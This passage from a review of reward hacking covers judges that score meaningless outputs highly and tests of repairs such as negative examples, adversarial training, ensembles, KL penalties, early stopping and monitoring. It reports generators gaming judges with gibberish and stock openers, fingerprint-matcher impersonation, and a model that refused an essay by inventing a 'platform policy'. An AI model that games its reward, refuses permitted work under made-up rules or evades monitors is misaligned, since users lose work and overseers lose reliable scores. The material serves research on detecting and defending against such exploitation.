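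Duan and colleagues searched for text that preserved a given sentence, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched only for a high score, so the findings don't imply that the gibberish from Zhang and colleagues contains hidden answers. To check for hidden content with a similar reconstruction test, researchers could give the programming names that outscored GPT-5's story to several unrelated language models, without the original request, and ask them to put the text into plain language. If the models independently produced a story about a girl and her dog, the output would contain more than people can see. If each produced a different story, or none, there would be no reason to think that the high score reflected hidden content.

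## Tests of changes to the judge

A developer who finds that a judge accepts meaningless outputs can try to repair it by retraining it on outputs it wrongly accepted, combining it with other judges, making it reject unfamiliar inputs, or leaving something out of its instructions. The repaired judge is also fixed, and the next generator will optimise against it. Some researchers test a repair by running the new judge on worthless outputs they already have. Others run a fresh search against it, which is a harder test because the search can adapt to the repair.

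### Negative examples

The most direct repair is to add worthless outputs to the judge's training data, labeled as worthless. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on LeNet, their digit classifier. They gave the network an eleventh label for fooling images and retrained it with 6,000 patterned images under that label, about as many as it had for each digit. They then evolved new images to fool the retrained network, added 1,000 of them to the training data and trained again. They repeated this until they had fourteen retrained networks. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data.

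The retrained networks learned to recognise the fooling images they had trained on, but evolution kept producing new ones. The first retrained network still gave many unrecognisable images 99.99% confidence. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the median confidence of the evolved images was 97.4% for the first retrained network and 99.15% for the last. It fell to 72.5% for one network in between and to 76.1% for another, but rose above 97% in the round after each drop. The networks still classified digits well, with error rates between 0.83% and 1.01%.

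The small linear judge described above suggests why retraining can fail. If it has an extra label for fooling images, the difference between a digit's score and that label's score is still a weighted sum of the pixels, so some image always maximises it. Retraining changes the weights and so the image, but the new image may be just as meaningless. A deep network could in principle give low scores to all meaningless images, but training on a few thousand examples doesn't guarantee that it will.

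Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterned images under a 1,001st label, about seven times as many as a typical label has. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new label had no more images than the others, though for digits extra examples made no difference.

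Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network can distinguish patterned images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. To test what the ImageNet network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, which uses the same drawing method as the fooling images. The network labelled 45 of them as fooling images, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. This supports their explanation, but it also means the network had partly learned to reject a drawing style, even when people could recognise what was drawn.

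The new search used the same drawing method as the old one, so it does not show how the retrained network would respond to static or to images made by gradient ascent. The search also ran for only 5,000 generations. Gupta, Adami and Dolson later raised AlexNet's confidence in evolved images considerably by searching for longer, so a longer search here might have exceeded 11.7%.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to LLM judges. They took 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had graded and randomly chose 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces what the solution will do, and labelled it NO. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and tested them with the ten worthless replies from their audit, none of which appeared in the new training examples.

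The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case, when the reply to NaturalReasoning questions was a colon. The 32-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse, accepting 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. Many of the new training examples resemble the phrase "Let's solve this problem step by step.", but none resembles a blank space or a full stop, so what the judges learned extended to other kinds of empty reply.

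The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, one of the judges in the audit, was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 160,000 graded answers, but without the truncated ones. The table compares average false positive rates.

| Questions | Original model | After 160,000 graded answers | With 20,000 truncated answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
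| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Ordinary training in grading had already removed nearly all the errors on four of the five collections. The truncated answers made a clear difference only on NaturalReasoning.

A judge can also avoid false positives by rejecting too many answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked how the repaired judge graded real ones. The repair did little or no harm to this grading. The 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. Its accuracy was 94.5% on VerifyBench, compared with 95.0%, and 84.4% on a harder version of that test, compared with 82.5%.

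Zhao and colleagues go too far when they call the retrained judges consistently immune, because they tested those judges only on a fixed set of phrases. When they searched for new phrases, they used GPT-4o as the judge. A new search against the retrained judges might succeed, as it did with the digit classifier LeNet, even after LeNet had learned to reject the fooling images it had already seen.

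### Training a judge against an attacker

A fresh search can also supply the negative examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a method called Adv-RM, in which reinforcement learning trains a generator to find answers that the target reward model overrates. Since nobody can check every answer by hand, a second reward model stands in for true quality. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the generator's reward is

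R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same request. Answers below that threshold earn less than any answer above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while one that scores 3 on both earns −27. The generator therefore looks for answers on which the two models disagree, and in which the second model sees little value.

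The researchers attacked three leading reward models. Four people compared the resulting answers with ordinary ones and preferred the ordinary answer in 100% of the comparisons for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request. The largest model overrated answers without punctuation, which a person could still read, so not all of the answers were meaningless.

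The researchers tested the repair on smaller judges with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attack answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model with the same method and repeated the process. They report that the attack no longer succeeded after two rounds.

That is stronger evidence than a test with old outputs, but it comes from one method of attack. The method misses any answer that both reward models overrate, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers also used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to decide whether attacks on the repaired judges had succeeded. When the attacks were against Llama-Nemotron, DeepSeek-R1 had rated only 71% as successful, while people rated 83% as successful, so it may have missed some successful attacks here too. Nobody appears to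 have tried the scrambling search of Zhang and colleagues on a judge repaired in this way.

With the repaired judges, the researchers could also train ordinary generators for two to three times as many steps before quality fell below that of the starting model. The best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training for too long did less damage. The judges' accuracy on the original RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0.

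More negative examples did not always help. Using more than about 1,000 pairs produced worse generators, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the attack answers. Two rounds also tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a judge that scores single steps of a mathematical solution, along with a generator that attacks it. The generator receives a correct step and tries to turn it into a wrong one that the judge will accept. It earns +1 if the judge accepts the wrong step, 0 if the judge rejects it and −1 if the step is still correct. The judge earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Each model trains for five updates while the other stays frozen. Half of the judge's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past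 versions of the generator, so that the judge does not forget earlier mistakes.

The generator's mistakes became subtler during training. In a problem about a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out the probabilities for two cases correctly but took their plain average, although one was twice as likely as the other.

This training does not cover fooling outputs, because a program discards any altered step that differs too much from the original. The altered step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and no more than about a third of its text may differ. Gibberish would fail these checks, and so, almost certainly, would the sentence announcing a step-by-step solution that Tiwari and colleagues' generator learned to give in answer to every problem. The judge may still learn to reject both, but this training does not directly teach it to.

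Juneja and colleagues mainly measured how well the judge helps other models solve problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier judge of this kind, but an equally weighted average of their published results for four models and five tests gives a gain of about 2.3 points. They also trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, with the finished judge's scores as the reward. Its accuracy on a test of 500 mathematics problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer. Training the model to raise the judge's scores did not end in empty answers, but this is weaker evidence that the judge is hard to fool than a test with attacks designed to fool it would be.

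The paper also gives a proof that the two players converge to an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof concerns idealised players that can adjust their probabilities freely, and Juneja and colleagues do not claim that real networks reach this state. Even at equilibrium, the judge would be robust only to the errors that this generator is allowed to make.

### Several judges at once

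An output that exploits a quirk of one judge should fail with another judge that lacks the quirk. The evolved images seemed to fit this expectation, since only about a fifth of those that fooled AlexNet or GoogLeNet kept their label on the other network. But the search that produced those images used only one network as the judge. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a search against three networks at once, which scored each image by the average of their confidences. The third network, CaffeNet, is closely related to AlexNet.

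After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. These images must have fooled all three networks to some extent, because even if two networks give 100%, the third must give at least 70% to reach that average. The median over all labels was 65.2%, lower than the 88.1% for AlexNet alone after 5,000 generations. Two networks can produce an average of 65.2% if each gives 98% and the third gives zero, and AlexNet and CaffeNet could often have been those two. So the ensemble made fooling harder but did not prevent it, and it gave far less protection than the test with ready-made images had suggested.

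Taking the lowest of the three confidences would be stricter than averaging them, but it still would not guarantee meaningful images. Dujmović and colleagues picked evolved images because networks agreed about them, and people did worse than chance on those images.

In *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about text. Ensembles helped most when their members came from separately pretrained language models rather than differing only in fine-tuning. Even then, some errors remained because all the members shared them.

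A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of K judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / K.

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges cut it only to 60%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. A search reduces the benefit further by concentrating on the outputs where the judges' errors coincide.

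Developers can also treat disagreement between reward models as a warning and subtract the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If two reward models give an answer 6 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 3, so the corrected score is 0. An answer that both models score at 10 keeps its 10, even if it is gibberish.

In a controlled test, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* compared this kind of disagreement with the scores of a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. The correlation was almost zero (−0.05) on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from the attacking generator. Subtracting disagreement therefore adds noise while a generator writes normal answers and becomes useful once its answers turn strange. However, the result for attack answers follows partly from the test's design, because the generator was set up to find answers that one of the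 two models scored low. This also limits what one can conclude from the paper's finding that attacks on one Nemotron model did not fool the other.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Fooling outputs are usually unlike anything in the judge's training data, so one possible defense is to keep the judge from scoring unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested lowering the judge's confidence when a generative model assigns the input a low probability, p(x).

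Once generative models had improved enough to test this, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test pictures. A filter that rejects improbable images would therefore have accepted the house numbers and rejected some of the animals.

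The researchers traced part of the effect to simple statistics. The house numbers have similar average pixel values to the CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less, which places them near the centre of the model's distribution. The small linear judge's copied image would also pass a filter of this kind. The house numbers are ordinary photographs that nobody had optimised to pass. A search that included p(x) in its score could look for an image that passes both the classifier and the filter.

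The equivalent for text is to reject answers to which a language model assigns a low probability. Such a filter should catch strings of programming names. It would probably accept "Thought process:", which is a normal way to begin an answer, and Zheng and colleagues' constant reply passed a filter of this kind.

Open-set rejection lets a classifier answer "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, recorded the typical raw scores of correctly labelled training photographs for each label. When a new image's scores are too far from the typical ones, their method moves some of the confidence to an extra "unknown" label. In tests on fooling images and photographs of unfamiliar objects, it rejected many that an ordinary network would have accepted. The fooling images came from searches against ordinary networks, so they were not designed to get past this method.

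Suppose a developer using the linear judge notices that natural images have sums around 3 and rejects every image with a sum above 6. The copied 100-pixel image, with its sum of 10, no longer passes. But the pixel-flipping search can stop once 80 of the 100 pixels match, where the sum is exactly 6 and the confidence is 99.8%, compared with 95% for a typical natural image. Rejecting extreme scores limits how far a fooling output can outscore a real one, but outputs within the limit can still be meaningless.

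Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, aimed for a guarantee instead. Alongside the classifier, they use two simple density models built from bell curves, one for the training data and one for everything else. Let r be the first density divided by the second, each multiplied by the assumed share of such inputs. The method combines the classifier's answer with an even spread over the labels, in proportion to r. With M labels, the confidence can then never exceed

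(r + 1/M) / (r + 1).

With ten labels, the confidence is at most 10.9% when r is 0.01, barely more than the 10% of an even spread. The limit is 55% when r is 1 and 99.1% when r is 100. Because r approaches zero far from the training data, multiplying an input by a large number doesn't drive the confidence to 100%, unlike in the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analysed.

Because the densities are simple, the researchers could also calculate a limit on the network's confidence for every image within a certain distance of a noise image. Their gradient-based searches in these neighbourhoods could drive ordinary networks to high confidence, but no search can exceed the calculated limit on a network with the guarantee. This is the only remedy here whose protection does not depend on how hard someone searches.

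The guarantee covers only the region where r is small. A meaningless pattern can still receive high confidence if it is close to the training images as measured by these density models. The experiments also used small images, such as digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Such a guarantee for a reward model would need a simple density for texts that separates meaningful answers from gibberish, which is much harder to define.

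More recent methods for language models lower the scores of unfamiliar answers but do not provide such a limit. Yu, Wu and Block analysed one of these methods in 2026, but their proof does not cover a generator trained against the corrected score.

### Robust training

Robust training, also called adversarial training, changes every training example in the way that hurts the judge most. For an image x with label y, the network's weights θ solve

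minimise over θ the average of max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y),

where δ is any change within a permitted size. The altered images keep their original labels, unlike negative examples, which the judge learns to reject.

A linear judge shows how this affects the features a judge uses. Suppose feature i has an average value of μᵢ in the direction of the correct label, and an opponent may shift every feature by up to ε. A weight of size |wᵢ| then adds |wᵢ|μᵢ to the score of a typical example and loses |wᵢ|ε to the opponent, a net contribution of

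|wᵢ| (μᵢ − ε).

In the worked example, a pixel that matches its weight in 65% of images has an average value of 0.3. If the opponent may shift each pixel by 0.4, giving such a pixel any weight does more harm than good, so the judge does best to ignore it. A hundred of these weakly predictive pixels can then no longer combine into a high score. The judge still uses only features that differ between labels by more than the opponent can shift them, and people are more likely to notice differences of that size.

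Gradient ascent on a robust judge has to change the picture visibly to raise the score. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They sampled a blurry starting image from a simple statistical model of the chosen category, then changed its pixels to raise a robustly trained classifier's score for that category. This produced recognisable animals and objects, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary classifier tends to produce noise.

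This experiment ran a fresh search against the changed judge and found images with meaningful content. It is one of the most encouraging results for any remedy, but there are reasons for caution. The blurry starting images already contained some of the category's typical colours and shapes. One measure of picture quality, the Inception score, relies on another image classifier, so it is not independent evidence of what people see. The search also followed the gradient only a limited distance, and a different search might find other images.

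Other results suggest that some meaningless inputs remain after robust training. Feather and colleagues found that people still had more trouble recognizing the late-stage metamers of robustly trained networks than natural images. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to robustly trained ReLU networks, because it depends on the network's form and not on how it was trained.

The evidence from text is less encouraging, because a larger search removed most of the extra resistance that Tamber and colleagues had trained into a retriever. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small, harmless change to an image. Slightly brightening a pixel doesn't affect what a picture shows, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of an answer.

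### Leaving out the question

A developer can also change the input to an LLM judge without retraining it. Zhao and colleagues suspected that large judges were solving the problem themselves, so they removed the question from the instructions, leaving only the reply and the reference answer. The table shows the average false positive rates for their ten worthless replies.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
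|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

This simple change removed nearly all the larger judge's errors in mathematics. It also worked well on Multi-subject RLVR, one of the two general collections, but the larger judge still accepted half of the worthless replies to NaturalReasoning questions. Self-solving cannot explain these errors, because the judge could not see the questions. The judge may be more lenient on NaturalReasoning because the reference answers are often long and need specialist knowledge to compare, but Multi-subject RLVR has the same difficulty.

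The averages again don't show which replies a generator would be most likely to exploit. Without the question in its prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" for 62.4% of the NaturalReasoning questions. Qwen2.5-7B accepted it for 22.2% of the MATH questions, down from 31.0%. A generator that answers fewer than 22% of such questions correctly could still earn more reward by writing "Solution" than by trying to answer them. The researchers used the same ten replies as before and did not search for ones that suit the shorter instructions.

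Leaving out the question can also make good answers harder to grade. For example, a question might offer Paris as option A and Rome as option B. If the reference answer is "B" and the reply is "Rome", a judge that cannot see the question cannot match the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the change for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere. Their comparison covers only worthless replies, so it does not show how many correct answers the judge would reject without the question.

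## Tests of limits on the generator and of monitoring

Developers can also keep the judge as it is and restrict the generator, or monitor the training run and stop it when something looks wrong. The judge's errors remain, so a restriction helps only if it keeps the generator from producing outputs that the judge scores wrongly, and monitoring helps only if it reveals a problem before the generator becomes useless.

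### The KL penalty

The most common restriction on a language model in training is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard form. For an answer x, training maximises

J(x) − β log [P_new(x) / P_old(x)],

where P_new(x) is the probability that the generator now gives to the answer and P_old(x) the probability under the starting model. The log-ratio is large when the generator has learned to produce something that the starting model would hardly ever write. Its average over the generator's answers is the KL divergence, and β sets the charge per unit. Training programs usually calculate the log-ratio token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

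Suppose a string of gibberish scores 40 and has a log-ratio of 500, while a good answer scores 17 and has a log-ratio of 10. After the penalty, their scores are 40 − 500β and 17 − 10β.

| β | Gibberish | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 16.9 |
| 0.047 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 16 |

The two are equal at β = 23/490, or about 0.047, and the good answer wins at any higher value.

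These scores resemble the averages for gibberish and for GPT-5's answers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained without the penalty. A log-ratio of 500 is low for a long output, since it averages only 0.24 per token over 2,048 tokens. If the starting model gave every token a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the trained generator produced the same string every time, the log-ratio would be about 23,600, and a β of 0.001 would be enough. Repetition lowers the penalty on gibberish, because a language model assigns a higher probability to a fragment that has already appeared several times.

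The penalty does much less against short, common phrases. *GARDO* includes a formula for the best possible generator under the penalty. For any two outputs,

P_new(x₁) / P_new(x₂) = [P_old(x₁) / P_old(x₂)] × exp([J(x₁) − J(x₂)] / β).

When two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, only the judge's score determines which one the generator favors. In the worked example of a collapsing run, bare openers began as one response in a thousand and scored 0.9 on average, while real attempts scored 0.5. If these were the generator's only two options, openers would make up practically all of its output at β = 0.01, the value in the run that collapsed. Their share would fall to half at β = 0.058, 5% at 0.1 and 0.7% at 0.2.

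But a β of 0.2 also limits real improvement. If a better way of solving problems earned 0.1 more reward than the old one, its frequency relative to the old one would grow by a factor of only 1.6. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that the penalty reduces reward hacking significantly but restricts what the generator can learn.

Experiments with the KL penalty have had mixed results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests language models of three sizes. Training with a KL penalty, at the best strength for each size, raised scores on the paper's measure of quality from 12.8% to 16.9%, from 20.6% to 27.6% and from 26.3% to 52.8%. Training without any restriction mostly improved scores only modestly. The paper's own method, which penalises large gradients during training, did better than the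 KL penalty.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found no such benefit. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. By the gold judge's scores, the generator ended up exploiting the training judge similarly at every setting.

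The right β depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, β must also rise tenfold to have the same effect, so even the largest value that Liu and colleagues tried may have been too small. To find a good value, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the training judge, because the judge's score is highest with no penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage without repairing the score, and notes that some recent large training runs have dropped it.

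### Generator priors for images

In an image search, researchers can go further and allow only pictures that a trained image generator can produce, a restriction known as a generator prior. The search then adjusts the code c, the list of numbers that the image generator g turns into a picture, and looks for

c* = argmax J(g(c)).

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who had made the fooling images of 2014, tried this in 2016 with Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox. Gradient ascent on the code produced many pictures that people could recognise as the object in the classifier's label, because the image generator had learned to produce natural-looking pictures rather than static.

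The prior does not change the classifier, which still gives the earlier static the same high confidence, but it can limit the scores a search reaches. Freiberger and colleagues' search through an image decoder reached much lower CLIP scores than their unrestricted search over pixels, although the two searches also used different methods.

*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) found that realistic pictures can fool a judge too. Phone sensors capture only part of a fingerprint, so a phone stores several partial prints and unlocks if a finger matches any of them. The researchers trained an image generator on real fingerprints, then ran an evolutionary search over the 100 numbers the generator takes as input, looking for images that matched as many people as possible in a commercial fingerprint matcher. The matcher held 12 partial prints for each person, and the search ran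 for three days for each fingerprint.

When the matcher was set to accept 0.1% of non-matching pairs by mistake, the method could impersonate 23% of the people in the dataset. At a looser setting of 1%, it could impersonate 77%. If the matcher's errors were independent, an ordinary stranger's print would match at least one of a person's 12 prints about 1.2% of the time at the stricter setting and 11.4% at the looser one.

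The generated images look like fingerprints but belong to nobody. The prior made them realistic without making the matcher more accurate. It may also have made the weakness harder to notice, because Bontrager and colleagues report that images reconstructed from earlier artificial prints look so synthetic that a system could probably detect them. A generator prior is therefore useful to someone who wants a picture of a lion, but realistic results are no evidence that the judge is sound.

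### Early stopping

If quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can keep the version from before the fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this would help. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions.

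In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. In a second run, on science questions, it peaked at 67.5% and dropped to about 46% by step 600. Stopping training at the peak would have preserved about 3 percentage points in medicine and more than 20 in science.

Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion would reliably earn the generator a reward. In science, this raised the peak by about 2 points and reduced the later fall from 21.5 points to between 16.4 and 18.0. In medicine, the peak hardly changed, so a developer who stopped the original run at its peak would have done about as well.

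It is hard to know when to stop a run. *EvalStop* (2026), which proposes stopping runs automatically, gives the example of a run in which the score on an outside test peaks about 55% of the way through while the reward model's score keeps rising. However, the timing of the peak varies a great deal.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an LLM judge known weaknesses by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praise for itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Exploitation, as the researchers defined it, began between steps 68 and 478. The model tended to exploit a feature earlier if the feature was more common in good answers at the start of training. Stopping training at a fixed step may therefore work for one judge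 but be far too late for another.

### Output filters

A developer can also discard outputs that are disfluent, repetitive or too short, but such a filter is itself a fixed judge. If F(x) is the filter's score and t its threshold, the generator now searches for the highest judge score J(x) among outputs with F(x) ≥ t, and this search still doesn't take real quality into account.

A repetition filter would probably reject the strings of "Concat" in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, but a new search could vary the fragments. A minimum length of 30 tokens would reject the bare openers from the collapsed run. It would also reject a correct one-number answer, and a generator could pad its outputs to pass. A fluency filter would probably accept the openers.

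*NOVER* (2025) describes a filter used during training. The reward depended on how well a model's written reasoning predicted the reference answer. In early versions, the reasoning grew into long, garbled text or shrank to a keyword, such as the name of the problem's subject. The researchers then added a reward for efficiency and a filter that gave invalid outputs a reward of zero. The generator partly recovered, but the problem kept returning. Training became stable only with the full method, which also keeps the model that calculates the reward in step with the generator. Because the judge was then no longer fixed, the filter alone does not explain the success.

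### A second judge

The most direct warning is an independent measure of quality that stops rising while the training score keeps rising. This measure can be a second judge not used in training or, for questions with definite answers, the number of correct answers. Besides the medical run of Yang and colleagues, three recent works give numbers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two LLM judges' ratings of a generator. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes an agent that searches for answers and earns partial credit for overlapping words. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on training a model to answer legal questions.

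| Run | Training score | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Rose to 72% | Second judge: 31.2% at its peak, then 28.2% on average |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, steps 320 to 460 | 1,808 to 1,972 | Second judge: 803 to 502 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Steady at 0.50 | Exactly correct answers: 26.8% to 19.9% |
| *Better Call Reward*, steps 15 to 45 | −0.350 to −0.088 | Correct answers: 50.0% to 33.3% |

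The second row uses Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a fall of 301 points means the second judge would prefer the earlier version in about 85% of comparisons. In the third row, the training score did not rise, so a developer who looked only for suspicious improvement would have missed the decline.

Yang and colleagues look at whether each judge's scores rise or fall rather than at the gap between them, because a gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. A constant bias in either judge would raise or lower all of its scores, but could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They acknowledge that the second judge's errors could change as the generator changes, which would weaken this argument.

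Frequent checks can be expensive. In one experiment, the second judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic tests.

A second judge can also make the same mistake as the first. Liu and colleagues trained some judges to reason in writing before giving a score, partly by copying the gold judge's reasoning. Generators trained against these judges got increasingly high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. One of them, a Llama 3.1 model, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, and the gold judge gave one of its refusals 9 out of 9. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model had claimed that a "platform policy" prohibited writing, invented the policy's text and added a note praising its own refusal.

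The response is readable English but does not attempt the essay, so it is a fooling output. Rewording the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not solve the problem.

The gold judge may have erred because the training judge had copied its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out the copying, the two judges' scores diverged. Yet the generator that the gold judge had rated highly also did well with GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the 250 creative-writing requests of Arena-Hard-V2, a public test that uses GPT-4.1 as a judge, it scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A falling score from a second judge is therefore a good reason to stop training, but a rising one does not prove that the outputs are meaningful.

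### Length, divergence and training logs

Sudden changes in answer length or KL divergence are very easy to record. The collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues showed both, and answer lengths also revealed the two failures in *NOVER*. But these observations come from runs that had already failed. Neither study tested a preset alarm threshold to see how many failures it would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

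A low KL divergence is not reassuring by itself. In *Better Call Reward*, the divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45, when the number of correct answers to 84 test questions had already fallen from 42 to 28. If that figure is an average per token, as is common, the total for a 300-token answer would be about 2. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and sounded more like a lawyer's.

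Wang and colleagues tested whether automatic monitors could tell from the training logs when exploitation began. The monitors had no access to the score without the bonus. The best one was an AI agent that compared early and late outputs and ran its own calculations. It found the problem in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, found no problem in three of the six runs. Giving one of them the training scores did not help.

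The comparison suggests that gradual changes are easier to find by looking across a whole run than by examining each step. It covered only runs in which the generator exploited the bonus, so it gives no false alarm rate for runs without exploitation. The exploits involved style, such as a favoured word or closing phrase, rather than meaningless outputs.

### Empty and random inputs

Before and during training, a developer can check that the judge gives low scores to a blank space, a full stop or random tokens. These tests take little compute. If a judge accepts a blank space for 5% of questions, a test with 100 questions has a 99.4% chance of revealing the problem.

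The test questions must resemble those in the training run, because a judge's error rate can vary widely between datasets. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as an answer to more than half of the MATH questions but to almost none of the Multi-subject RLVR questions.

The Llama-based reward model gave low scores to random tokens but not to optimised gibberish, so passing a test on random tokens proves little about whether a search could find gibberish that scores well.

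### Samples read by people

Reading outputs is the only one of these checks that does not depend on another automatic score. Liu and colleagues discovered the false refusals this way, after the gold judge had rated them highly. They inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

How many outputs someone has to read depends on how common the problem is. If a share s of outputs is meaningless, a random sample of n contains at least one with a probability of

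1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Reading a handful of responses is enough to notice the problem when 94% of them are the same two words, as in the collapsed run. A reviewer has to read about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. Reading the highest-scoring outputs first should shorten the search, because outputs that exploit the judge tend to be among them.

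People can judge such samples consistently if they know what to look for. In the study by Wang and colleagues, five of the researchers independently labelled a particular exploit as absent, weak or dominant in each of 120 responses, without knowing which stage of training the responses came from. Any two of them agreed on 85.1% of the labels on average, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120 responses. Only one response received both "absent" and "dominant" labels.

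These readers had studied a definition and examples of the exploit beforehand, whereas a developer checking a new run does not know what the generator has found. Neither study measured how often people notice a problem without such help. Researchers could measure this by mixing a known share of fooling outputs into ordinary ones and counting how many readers report them unprompted.
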